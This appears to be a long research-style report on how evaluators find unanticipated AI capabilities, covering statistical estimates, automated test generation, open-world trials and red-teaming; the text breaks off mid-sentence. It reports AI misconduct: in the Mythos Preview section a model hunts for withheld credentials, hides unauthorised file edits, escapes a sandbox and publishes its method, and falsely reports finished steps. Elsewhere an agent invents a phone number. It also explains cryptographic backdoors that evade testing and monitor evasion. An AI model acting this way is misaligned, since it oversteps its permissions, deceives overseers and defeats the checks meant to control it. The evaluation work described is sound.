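Software testers have a similar problem when they feed a program millions of random inputs to see what breaks. In 2018 Marcel Böhme treated each new behaviour of a program as a new species, so that testers could estimate the chance that the next input would reveal something new. But *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) notes that software testers usually want to cover all of a program's inputs and outputs evenly, whereas AI developers want to cover the ways people will actually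 use the system.

### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how much knowledge language models have that hasn't yet appeared in their answers. Their method, KnowSum, starts by giving a model the same request many times. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They checked the theorems against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases and the diseases against a medical catalogue, then merged different names for the same thing. Finally, they applied a smoothed Good-Turing estimator to the number of times each item appeared, to estimate how many new items would turn up in 100 times as many further answers.

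The table shows some of the results for theorems, using a strict count that accepts only items with "theorem" in the name.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share of the total already named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
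| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare. Estimating totals changed the rankings on other tasks too. When the models had to find medical documents, DeepSeek-V3 retrieved the largest number of relevant subject headings, 2,260 against 2,190 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its estimated total was lower, at 7,750 against 10,367. Li, Xin and colleagues say that models typically expressed only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, although seven of the nine named more than half of their estimated theorems.

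In tests that hid part of the data, KnowSum used a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict closely how many new theorems would appear in the rest. These tests extrapolated to at most three times as many further answers, while the published totals extrapolate to 100 times as many. The estimates levelled off at around 80 times as many, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show that the totals are right.

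The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest a more basic problem, which is that the estimate predicts only what more of the same prompting would bring out. It is hard to believe that this model knew only 201 theorems when a much smaller Llama model knew 1,331. Claude probably kept listing the same famous ones, and someone who asked it about obscure theorems by name would have found that it knew many more. Li, Xin and colleagues found that clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total.

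Theorems and diseases are also among the easiest things to count, because reference works list them. Li, Xin and colleagues point out that knowing a theorem's name isn't the same as understanding it, and that even proof techniques would be hard to sort automatically, since a complex proof can combine several.

### Deciding when to stop

Li, Hays and colleagues apply missing mass to failures instead of knowledge. They imagine a developer who gives a system one task after another, fixes or plans for each kind of failure that comes up, and wants to release the system once the chance of a new kind of failure is below a threshold such as 1%.

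If the developer calculates an ordinary 95% limit after every task and stops as soon as it drops below 1%, the limit no longer holds with 95% confidence, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues therefore construct a limit that holds at every step at once with the chosen confidence, so the developer can check as often as they like. On SWE-Chat, a collection of records of real work by coding agents, their limit was tighter than a Good-Turing limit with a simple correction for repeated checking, and even tighter than one that allows for only a single check.

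A developer can use the method without a complete list of failure types by counting a failure as new if none of the existing fixes would have dealt with it. But the developer still needs a rule for deciding whether an output contains a failure. That is easy if the agent has deleted a database, but an unanticipated capability may not look like a failure. Before people worried that models could recognise authors, a tester who saw a model correctly guess who had written a draft might have thought it clever and not recorded it as a failure.

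### What capability tests lack

Missing-mass estimates assume that testers sample tasks the way future uses will arise, but capability evaluations don't sample that way. Evaluators who choose 50 hacking tasks because they worry about hacking learn little about what accountants will ask for next year. Records of past use are more representative, but people ask for new things once they find out what a new model can do. Attackers' inputs are even less like a random sample, because attackers search for the unusual input that works. Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test tasks differ from real use in a known way, but nobody knows what the difference is for an unanticipated use.

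The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the company sorts its 1,000 office sessions so finely that no two are alike, every kind appears once and the estimated missing mass is 100%, but if it puts them all under "office work", the estimate is zero. Biologists have mostly settled where one beetle species ends and the next begins, but nobody has done the same for what an AI system can do. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the estimate to the conditions in which a machine-learning system has to operate, and counts conditions with too few samples to support reliable performance as well as unseen ones. That makes sense for a sensor with a limited set of conditions, but the conditions are much harder to define for a general-purpose model.

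Future uses won't be independent either. When one person finds a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards and posts it online, thousands of others can copy it within a day. An event that was one in a million during testing can then become common without any change to the model. The KnowSum data have a milder version of this problem, because a model asked to list 20 theorems is less likely to name one already on the list.

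Missing mass also differs from undiscovered capability because it concerns only what a system *does* in a given pattern of use, not what it *can* do. No number of sessions with GPT-4 Turbo alone would have revealed how much a debugger and other tools improved its hacking, and a Good-Turing estimate from those sessions would not have accounted for the improvement.

Even a perfect estimate measures how common the unseen events are, not how harmful they are. If 6% of future sessions involve new kinds of task, those tasks may all be as harmless as the knitting pattern. A system with a missing mass of one in ten million could be far more dangerous if the unseen event is a workable design for a pathogen. Estimating the risk would require multiplying each event's probability by the harm it could cause, and nobody can do that for harms nobody has described.

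The method can still be useful. A company that releases a coding agent to a few thousand customers and reads a random sample of their sessions comes close to meeting the conditions, at least for ordinary failures in similar use. The same counting can show whether an automated search for new tasks is still finding many new ones. In both cases, it can indicate that testers have a lot left to discover, and that result is more trustworthy than one indicating that they have found nearly everything.

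### Contexts that tests almost never sample

The mismatch between tests and real use matters most if the system behaves differently in the situations the tests leave out. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was hardly tested in snow but whose owner lives somewhere snowy. He then asks how badly a black-box tester, who sees only inputs and outputs, can go wrong.

In his model, the system has a hidden internal state that switches on in certain contexts. These contexts make up at most a fraction *ε* of test inputs but at least a fraction *δ* of real ones. Outside them, a dangerous system gives exactly the same outputs as a safe one. *L* is the difference in average harm between the two states, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tester draws *m* random test inputs and has to estimate the harm in real use, Srivastava proves that the average error in the worst case is at least

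(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>

Suppose the hidden context makes up one in 10,000 test inputs and 20% of real use, and the system always does harm in it and never elsewhere. After 1,000 tests, there is still a 90% chance that the tester has never met the context. If so, the tester can't tell whether the true rate of harm is zero or 20%, because the results would look the same. A guess of 10% is wrong by 10 percentage points either way. Srivastava's formula gives a more cautious minimum error of 4.5 points.

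The (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup> in the formula also produces the rule of three. With about 30,000 tests, the tester would have a 95% chance of meeting the context at least once, and the minimum error would be close to zero. The bound is therefore a serious limit when the context is extremely rare in tests, but much less of one when testers can run a few times 1/*ε* tests.

Srivastava constructs a case where choosing each input in light of earlier answers doesn't help the tester. He scatters the hidden contexts so randomly that every input has the same chance *ε* of triggering one, however the tester chooses it. With *m* inputs, the chance of finding one is at most *mε*. The minimum error is now (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*), which is only about 0.002 percentage points in the example because contexts scattered this way are, on average, as rare in real use as in tests. The result shows that clever questioning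 may not find the hidden context, but it doesn't show that missing it leads to a large mistake.

Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a context that is impossible for testers to find but common in use. Some functions are easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse without a secret key. He imagines a system that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a puzzle based on reversing such a function. People or software with the key can trigger the misbehavior every time, while a tester without it could search for longer than the age of the universe. The construction would fail if the tester could run the function forwards, because the tester could then easily make a puzzle together with its solution. It also requires someone to supply solutions during real use, which fits a deliberate backdoor much better than a skill that a model picked up by accident.

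#### What access to the internals adds

Srivastava also considers a white-box tester with a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal workings to detect whether the hidden state is on. A probe's quality *γ* is the share of "on" cases it gets right plus the share of "off" cases it gets right, minus 1, so a coin toss scores zero. By his formula, estimating the harm to within *ε*<sub>*R*</sub> with a probability of failure *η* takes

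18/(*γ*<sup>2</sup>*ε*<sub>*R*</sub><sup>2</sup>) × ln(12/*η*)

samples from real use and the same number from the test inputs. For a probe that is right 90% of the time, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 of each. The number doesn't grow as the hidden context becomes rarer in tests.

However, Srivastava lets only the white-box tester sample real use, an advantage that has nothing to do with internals. Anyone who can sample real use and recognise harm can measure the average directly, without a probe. By the standard inequality in Srivastava's proofs, 738 such samples would be enough for the same accuracy. A probe is more useful when harm is hard to see in the outputs, but then someone has to know what hidden state to look for and how accurate the probe is.

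The white-box formula itself is also doubtful. It relies on test inputs to measure how much harm the system does in the hidden state, even though those inputs almost never trigger that state. Srivastava posted the paper as a preprint in February 2026, and no journal or conference appears to have reviewed it. The proof of the white-box result still contains an abandoned calculation followed by a correction. The bound for random testing is much more secure, because it follows from short, standard steps that a reader can check.

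Srivastava acknowledges that his bounds concern worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models have hidden states like these. One especially strong assumption is that a dangerous system looks exactly like a safe one outside the hidden context. A model that can write an attack on one kind of network can usually do something similar on another, so its skill shows up in related tasks. A tester who knew how closely the tasks were related could learn a good deal from the ones they tried.

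#### A peer-reviewed result

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a compatible conclusion. It separates claims about average performance from claims about every case. Random sampling can support a claim about an average without any assumptions about how the model works. It can also cover many environments at once, and if they overlap enough, the number of tests needed grows only slowly with the number of environments. If they don't overlap, testers may have to examine each one separately.

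A claim about every case, such as "the model never helps with a weapon", is much harder to support than a claim about a rate, such as "the model answers 90% of customers' questions correctly". There are 10<sup>20</sup> ways to add two numbers of up to ten digits each, and a model could be right about all of them except a few thousand that nobody tries. Wu and colleagues prove that, for broad classes of possible models, black-box testers can't reliably distinguish perfect performance from performance with a small set of errors unless they try a substantial share of all the cases. To manage with fewer tests, they need to know something about how the model's behaviour on one case relates to its behaviour on others.

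Both of Wu and colleagues' results assume that the tester knows the full family of tasks that the claim covers. Even with this completeness assumption, they find that tests can't certify every case. They leave the situation in which testers know only part of the family to future work.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, also from ICML, argues that black-box tests of a model cannot guarantee that it will behave well after developers update it, even if it passed all of them. A limit that testers worked out for one version may therefore not apply to the next.

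### Finding out too late

Capabilities also grow from one model to the next, so testers need to know whether they will notice a dangerous level in time. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a simple mathematical model to study this. It puts danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the paper's examples, and testers estimate a system's danger from the most severe level that any test detects. Tests can miss dangers, so each part of the scale has a sensitivity *k*, the rate at which tests detect dangers of that severity. When a system is *d* levels past a threshold and *k* is constant over those levels, the chance that testers haven't noticed the crossing is e<sup>−*kd*</sup>.

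When systems are one level past the threshold, testers with a sensitivity of 2 have a 14% chance of not having noticed. The chance is 61% with a sensitivity of 0.5 and 90% with a sensitivity of 0.1. The table shows the chance, calculated with the same formula, that testers still haven't noticed by the time systems reach level 10.

| Tests and threshold | Strong tests (*k* = 2) | Weak tests (*k* = 0.5) |
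|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity everywhere, threshold at 5 | less than 0.01% | 8% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, threshold at 5 | 9% | 41% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, threshold at 8 | 82% | 82% |

Weak tests do surprisingly well if they cover the whole scale. On average, they detect that the threshold has been crossed about 1.5 levels late, compared with 0.5 levels for strong tests. Even strong tests do badly if they stop short of the threshold, because excellent tests for mild dangers can't detect severe ones.

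If testers put all their effort into severe dangers, they see little of the rise in ability towards the threshold, and may conclude that the danger is far off and cut their budget. If their sensitive tests also start only above the threshold, they detect the danger even later. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers.

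They also simulate developers who invest in tests early and then cut back under competitive pressure. For a while the estimates improve because the early tests still cover new systems. Then the systems become too capable for the tests, and the estimates quickly fall behind just when people have come to trust them. Mythos Preview likewise became too capable for one of the hacking benchmarks Anthropic was using.

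The percentages in this model are illustrations, not measurements. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to determine. They assume, for instance, that tests never give false alarms. The single scale is an even bigger simplification, because it leaves out any kind of danger that testers didn't include. The closest the model comes to representing such a danger is a stretch of the scale where the sensitivity is zero. The chance of missing a danger there is e<sup>0</sup>, or 100%, however far the capability advances, so people would have to discover it some other way, perhaps through an accident.

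## How can evaluators look for capabilities they have not thought of?

Open-ended testing, which explores a system without a fixed list of capabilities to check, may reveal a danger that nobody built a test for. Evaluators can have an AI model invent the tests, give the system a large real-world job and watch what it does, invite many people to try their own ideas, or study how people already use the system. Evaluators have found surprises with all of these methods, though more often odd failures and unwanted behaviour than new abilities.

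It is hard to search for capabilities without any list. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, designed an algorithm that works out what a game-playing program can do, using a game based on *The Legend of Zelda* as their main example. The algorithm gives the program random goals, records the states that the game passes through, and describes them in terms supplied by a user, such as "the monster is alive" and "the player is next to the monster". Whenever the description changes, the algorithm records a possible capability, then sets the program more challenges to find out when that capability works. It discovers, for example, that the player can defeat the monster when standing next to it. Nobody had to list that capability in advance, but the algorithm can only report capabilities that the user's terms can describe.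 If the user has no word for a locked door, the algorithm can't report that the program can unlock one.

### A model that writes the tests

Language models have a much larger vocabulary. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both parts. Their method, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), repeats five steps:

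1. The software keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!", and shows the scientist a sample of them.
2. The scientist proposes a new kind of task. It writes a short computer program containing two examples, instructions for the subject and a rule for scoring the answers. It can revise the program up to five times after seeing any errors and how well the subject did.
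3. The software finds the five most similar tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the proposal is "interestingly new" compared with them. If it isn't, the software discards it.
4. The subject tries the task five times, reasoning step by step.
5. The scoring rule checks answers that are simply right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the rest, such as short stories. The task then goes into the archive as a capability or a failure, with 60% as the threshold for success.

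In the main run, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. It produced 1,330 new tasks in 5,000 rounds, at a cost of about $450. Lu and colleagues sorted the tasks into 25 clusters, including logic puzzles, contract drafting, music and recipes.

They also asked crowd workers to check the results. The workers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automated scores, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of automated passes that people accepted with the share of people's passes that the automated scoring also gave, and 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult. As tasks got harder, the automated pass rate hardly changed, while the share of attempts that people judged as passes fell steeply. The automated scores are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where a new capability would matter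 most, and evaluators would have to check many false discoveries by hand.

### Surprising failures, ordinary successes

GPT-4o passed about 89% of the 1,330 tasks according to the automated scores, but few of those successes would have surprised anyone in 2025. Lu and colleagues' selected examples include a riddle about gravity, a 3×3 magic square and the rules for a card game. They were more impressed by a 17-clue logic puzzle, a variant of "Einstein's riddle" that they couldn't find online. But another of their selected successes is the standard 15-clue version, which has circulated since the 1960s, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer.

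The failures are more striking. Asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. When told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it didn't replace "dog". Few testers would have thought to include such easy tasks for a model that could draft contracts. These findings can help developers fix the model, but they don't help an evaluator who is worried about what it *can* do.

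Lu and colleagues also had trouble picking out the surprises. Crowd workers called about 37% of the tasks surprising, which would be nearly 500 of the 1,330. When the researchers asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, it sometimes flagged trivial successes and overlooked failures that they found interesting, so they ended up choosing the examples themselves. ACD can produce tasks that nobody on the team would have imagined, but people still have to recognise which results matter, and they could overlook a dangerous one. AI judges have a similar weakness. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found that they miss more manipulation when nobody tells them what kinds to look for.

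The format of the tasks also limits what ACD can discover. Each task is a single exchange of text, with no tools and no internet access, so the subject can't show that it can break into a network or work on a project for a week. ACD would probably even have missed the ability to recognise authors, because a fair test needs a text by a known writer that the subject has never seen, and the scientist has no way to fetch one. It could quote from its own training data, but the subject may have memorised the same passage.

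### Does the scientist share human blind spots?

The scientist model and the model used to judge which tasks are interestingly new were both trained on human writing, so they could easily miss the same things people do. Lu and colleagues didn't compare ACD's tasks with lists written by people, but they did vary the scientist and subject models separately.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks in 5,000 rounds | Clusters |
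|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The general categories stayed similar when a much weaker model, Llama 3 8B, replaced GPT-4o as the subject. But with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist instead of GPT-4o, the tasks became much more exotic, such as creating a language for an alien species that navigates by echoes. ACD's findings about a model therefore seem to depend more on which model writes the tests than on which one takes them.

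Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models, which could help because different models have different gaps. But Sonnet's extra tasks may reflect a bias toward certain topics as much as wide coverage. Nine of its 46 clusters, containing 633 tasks, have "quantum" in their names, including one on quantum-inspired music. Two models trained on much of the same web text may also share gaps, which a third model trained on that text wouldn't necessarily fill.

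At the end of the main run, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still new, compared with 27% over the whole run. Lu and colleagues reasonably conclude that ACD hadn't fully uncovered GPT-4o's capabilities. The 20% figure resembles an estimate of missing mass, but it covers only the tasks GPT-4o is likely to propose, not everything it can do.

It may also exaggerate how much new ground the search covered. *QD-Rec* (2026), a study of automated recommendations, likewise used a language model to decide what was new. The archive kept growing, but its diversity changed little after about the first 100 evaluations, probably because the model kept accepting new items from areas the archive already covered. ACD may do the same. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o, each of 500 rounds, covered roughly the same areas. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of a stable "signature" of the model's capabilities,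 but a scientist model that kept returning to the same subjects would produce the same pattern.

*Large Discovery Models* (2026) distinguishes exploration, which evaluates options that a search can already express, from discovery, which changes what the search can express. Running ACD for another 5,000 rounds would be mostly exploration. Giving the scientist a web browser, or letting the subject use tools for several days, would come closer to discovery.

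### Choosing tests and breeding models

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to divide a domain into capabilities and write tasks for them. The system treats the tested model's performance as a function over a map of these capabilities and chooses the next test where the result would be most informative, which can save a lot of testing. But a person still has to name the domain, so the system can help find unlisted skills only within that domain.

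In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) at the company Sakana AI combine the search for tasks with a search for models. They begin with at least three specialised versions of the same base model. Their software merges pairs of models by combining the changes that specialised training made to their weights, then adds random noise. It favours offspring that perform well and solve different tasks from the other models. Meanwhile, a scientist model makes the tasks harder, easier or different, depending on how many of the current models pass them.

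Each group's score was the share of benchmark questions that at least one member got right. Groups of eight small models beat GPT-4o by about 3% on average, across four families of base models. But GPT-4o had only one attempt at each question, while the group effectively had eight. When a single small model also had eight attempts, the groups beat it by only about 2%.

Even a modest gain matters to evaluators, because anyone who can download several models can try merging them, and tests on the published models don't cover what the merged ones might do. Evaluators shouldn't copy one choice by Dai and colleagues, whose software replaces any task that no model can solve with the task it came from. That makes sense for breeding models, since a task they all fail doesn't help to choose between them. An evaluator would want to keep it for the next generation, because a sudden pass could be the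 first sign of a new capability.

### Planting something for the search to find

Finding nothing is strong evidence that nothing is there only if the search would probably have found it. Software testers measure this by planting faults in a program and counting how many their tests catch. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) adapts this method to AI agents by planting changes in an agent's configuration and checking whether automatically generated conversations reveal them. Because an agent can respond differently each time, the researchers need a statistical test to decide whether the conversations have revealed a change.

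Evaluators could do something similar with capabilities. For instance, one team could secretly train a model to read an invented writing system, and another could run its usual search without knowing what to look for. After enough trials, the share of planted skills that the second team found would give a rough estimate of how good its search is.

The estimate would probably be too optimistic for the strangest capabilities, because somebody has to think of a skill before planting it. The agent study had a similar limit, since its planted changes were based on catalogues of failures that people had already seen in real use. A good result therefore wouldn't show that the search can find capabilities nobody has imagined, though a poor one would be a clear warning.

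### Real jobs in the real world

Evaluators can also give a system one large task and closely study everything it does. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends this for long, messy tasks that standard benchmarks can't capture. People step in when the system hits an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Afterwards they read the records of what it did.

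In the paper's trial, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It had a virtual Mac, an email account and the necessary developer accounts. In about 45 minutes it built a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times. Apple's rules or a software crash made four of these interventions unavoidable, and the fifth was needed because the agent forgot where it had stored some login details.

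The researchers had named the task in advance, so the agent's success was not strictly an unanticipated capability, but the records showed two surprising behaviors. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. It also reduced the cost of the trial, which came to about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed these checks to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. A test that recorded only whether the app reached the store would not have revealed either behavior.

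The trial also pointed to the risk of spammers flooding app stores with AI-written submissions, a harm that seldom appears on lists dominated by weapons and hacking. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

The paper surveys ten earlier trials by companies and independent researchers, including these five:

| Job | Reported cost | What the agents managed | Where they fell short |
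|---|---|---|---|
| Write a C compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs | About $20,000 | Compiled the Linux kernel and passed 99% of a standard set of tests | Beyond about 100,000 lines, bug fixes broke features that had worked |
| Write a web browser | $10,000–50,000 | Displayed real websites | Far from a finished product |
| Rebuild a popular web framework | About $1,100 | Reproduced 94% of its programming interface | The original's tests told the agents what to aim for |
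| Run a small office shop | Not disclosed | Made a weekly profit in a second phase | People talked it into giving away stock |
| Play *Pokémon Red* | Not disclosed | Won battles and advanced the story | Got stuck in one area for about 80 hours |

The failures help to show where low benchmark scores might reflect real gaps, and the successes set lower bounds on what agents can do. Someone who looked only at short programming tests could easily have missed that agents could keep a compiler project going for two weeks. But people still chose every job, so evaluators can learn whether an agent can run a shop only if someone gives it one to run.

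#### The cost in repeatability

Most of these trials happened once, so they can't establish how often a system would succeed. Even when a system succeeds, people may have helped it more than they realised.

Comparing models is also difficult. Two runs of the same model can differ more than runs of two different models, and the internet changes between trials. An agent that repeats the App Store task next year might find an account of the first attempt online. Readers often have to rely on the people who ran the trial, who may also have built the system. The team that ran the App Store trial released its full logs so that others could check its claims. But logs of long tasks can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and even with automated help a reader may miss something important.

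These drawbacks matter less for finding new capabilities than for measuring known ones. An evaluator who sees something unexpected in a single trial can then design a repeatable test for it.

### Pooling many people's ideas

A team of 20 people can think of only a limited number of tasks to try. Suppose one person in a hundred would think of trying a particular task with a new model. A random sample of 20 people has an 18% chance of including at least one person who would try it, while a random sample of 450 has a 99% chance.

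Researchers from 132 institutions contributed to BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models that appeared in 2022. They could propose almost anything. One task asked models to guess a film from a row of emoji, which the largest models could sometimes do. A safety team would probably not have thought to test for that. BIG-bench was also an important source for the dispute about sudden jumps in ability, partly because it included so many things that nobody had measured before.

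The contributors weren't a random sample of humanity, though. Many worked on machine learning, and they had to write tasks that a computer could score. The 99% figure applies only if they were as likely as other people to think of the missing idea. If only a forger or a midwife would think of it, adding more computer scientists may not help. A fixed collection of tasks also becomes outdated, because new models may be able to do things that contributors in 2022 had no reason to test.

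Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, lets participants adapt to what they see. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attempts by 324 crowd workers to get harmful responses from language models. The workers chose their own approaches, and the researchers grouped the attempts by subject. The total overstates the diversity of ideas, because about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attempts. The exercise was also designed to find harmful answers, so a worker who found an impressive but apparently harmless skill had little reason to report it.

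Experts can explore in more depth. Anthropic gave outside partners an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and let them decide how to test its hacking skills. The model became the first to complete one of their private simulated networks from start to finish. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. The partners could choose their methods, but only within a field Anthropic had already named. This kind of exploration is good at finding new ways a familiar danger could arise. To find an unfamiliar danger, a company would also need some experts with no assigned subject, and it is hard to know whom to invite.

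### Watching how people use a system

Once a model is in use, anyone who uses it can discover capabilities that evaluators did not think of. A company can't read millions of conversations one by one, and if it sorts them into categories chosen in advance, it may overlook anything new.

In 2024 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system that finds categories in conversation data. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model names each group and arranges the groups under broader headings. In a sample of a million conversations, programming was the most common use, but Clio also found groups of conversations in which people wanted their dreams interpreted or help with Dungeons & Dragons. In another case it revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for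 search engines. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so checking them one at a time would have missed the network.

Other researchers have used related methods on conversations and training data:

- *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew 26,070 open-ended requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers had a model sort them into known types and point out new ones.
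- *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) looks for mistakes in conversations with AI systems. Its method starts with some known types of error, groups conversations that contain unknown types, and writes a definition for each new type.
- *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies how training changed a model's responses to a random sample of real requests, and groups the changes with the training examples that resemble them. Without anyone specifying what to look for, it brought up changes in formatting, wordiness and contaminated training examples.

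None of these results is a new capability. Clio groups conversations by what people asked for, so a large group of requests to identify who wrote an anonymous text would show that people were curious but not whether the model answered correctly. Someone would have to notice the group and then test whether the model can identify authors. Rare uses are even harder to spot because Clio protects privacy by leaving out groups with too few people, which can hide the one person who has discovered how to do something dangerous.

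### What a 24-hour review missed

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview allows a direct comparison between a short search and monitored use. The company expected the model to be unusually capable, so it reviewed an early version for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely in tools that can act on company computers. A small group ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on dangerous tasks, and had security specialists test whether it would try to steal its own weights.

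The reviewers found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and they recommended going ahead. But they noted as warning signs that the model was better than its predecessor at carrying out secret side tasks without a monitor detecting them, and that it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not.

Staff then began using the model, and automated monitoring checked the records. Over the following weeks, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions. In several cases, the model searched the memory of running programs for login credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. In another case, it found a way to edit files without permission, then kept the edits out of the change history. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations for everybody. Anthropic acknowledges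 that the 24-hour review didn't catch the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only during monitored use.

The company gives several reasons. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to occur in long working sessions, which are hard to imitate in automated tests. Restricting the model to a small group made the review safer but exposed the model to fewer kinds of situations. The short deadline encouraged reviewers to focus on obvious problems.

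Rare behavior is easy to miss in a small sample. Monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. At a rate of one in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing even one attempt. Clear cases of covering up wrongdoing occurred in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, so reviewers would need at least 3 million sessions for the same chance of seeing one.

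The review looked for bad behaviour rather than unknown skills, and most of what it missed was about the model's tendencies, so the incidents are only indirect evidence of how well a short review would find new capabilities. But a skill that appears only in long sessions with real tools would be hard to find for the same reasons, and some of the incidents required considerable technical skill.

Before the review began, Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.6 summarise several hundred thousand of the transcripts from Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning and rate how surprising or concerning each was. This didn't require a list of specific behaviours to look for, and it revealed that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. The model attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In a separate test, a simulated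 user told the model to escape from a sandbox and contact the researcher in charge. It escaped with the same technique, sent the message, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

According to Anthropic, its staff had seen loosely similar behaviour in training before they deployed the early versions internally, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real work. The company had a useful clue but still underestimated the risk. Reading training transcripts is still one of the most promising methods, because it can reveal what a model does before any customer has access to it.

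### Finding out after the first use

Watching a system can reveal a capability only after someone, or the system itself, has used it. That is good enough when the first use does little damage, as when a model names the author of a newspaper column, but much less useful when the first use could cause a disaster, as when a model designs a dangerous virus. Reading training transcripts doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because a model in training can already act on any computer it manages to reach.

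Companies can make early uses safer by starting with their own staff or a few trusted partners, and reading the records of those uses before giving more people access. This works best if the early users resemble the later ones. Anthropic's programmers gave Mythos Preview plenty of chances to misuse login credentials, but they probably didn't ask it for many of the things a fraudster would. Small pilots with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, though rare problems may not have come up. If a company publishes a model's weights, people can run it on their own computers, and the company has no records of those uses to read.

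## Can looking inside a model replace a list of things to test?

Testers who have a model's weights can study the numbers it computes while producing an answer, as well as the answer. Some researchers hope this will eventually reduce the need for imagination. If they could list everything a model represents internally, evaluators could read the list instead of guessing what might be on it.

Researchers at Anthropic suggested in 2022 that a complete list of a model's features could help support the claim that it would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. A feature is an internal direction, or pattern of activity, that stands for something, such as the city of Paris or a mistake in a program. They hoped the list would also help with unknown unknowns, since in a sense it would cover everything the model does.

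This hope is called enumerative safety. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an ambitious dream that a complete list of features could explain a model's computations well enough to guarantee that the model won't behave dangerously. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) says such a list might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", but calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

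### How researchers extract features

When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can't interpret them one by one, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations and uses more directions than there are numbers. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts come up at once.

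A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. Researchers run the original model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each set of activations *x* from a large dictionary of directions *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on:

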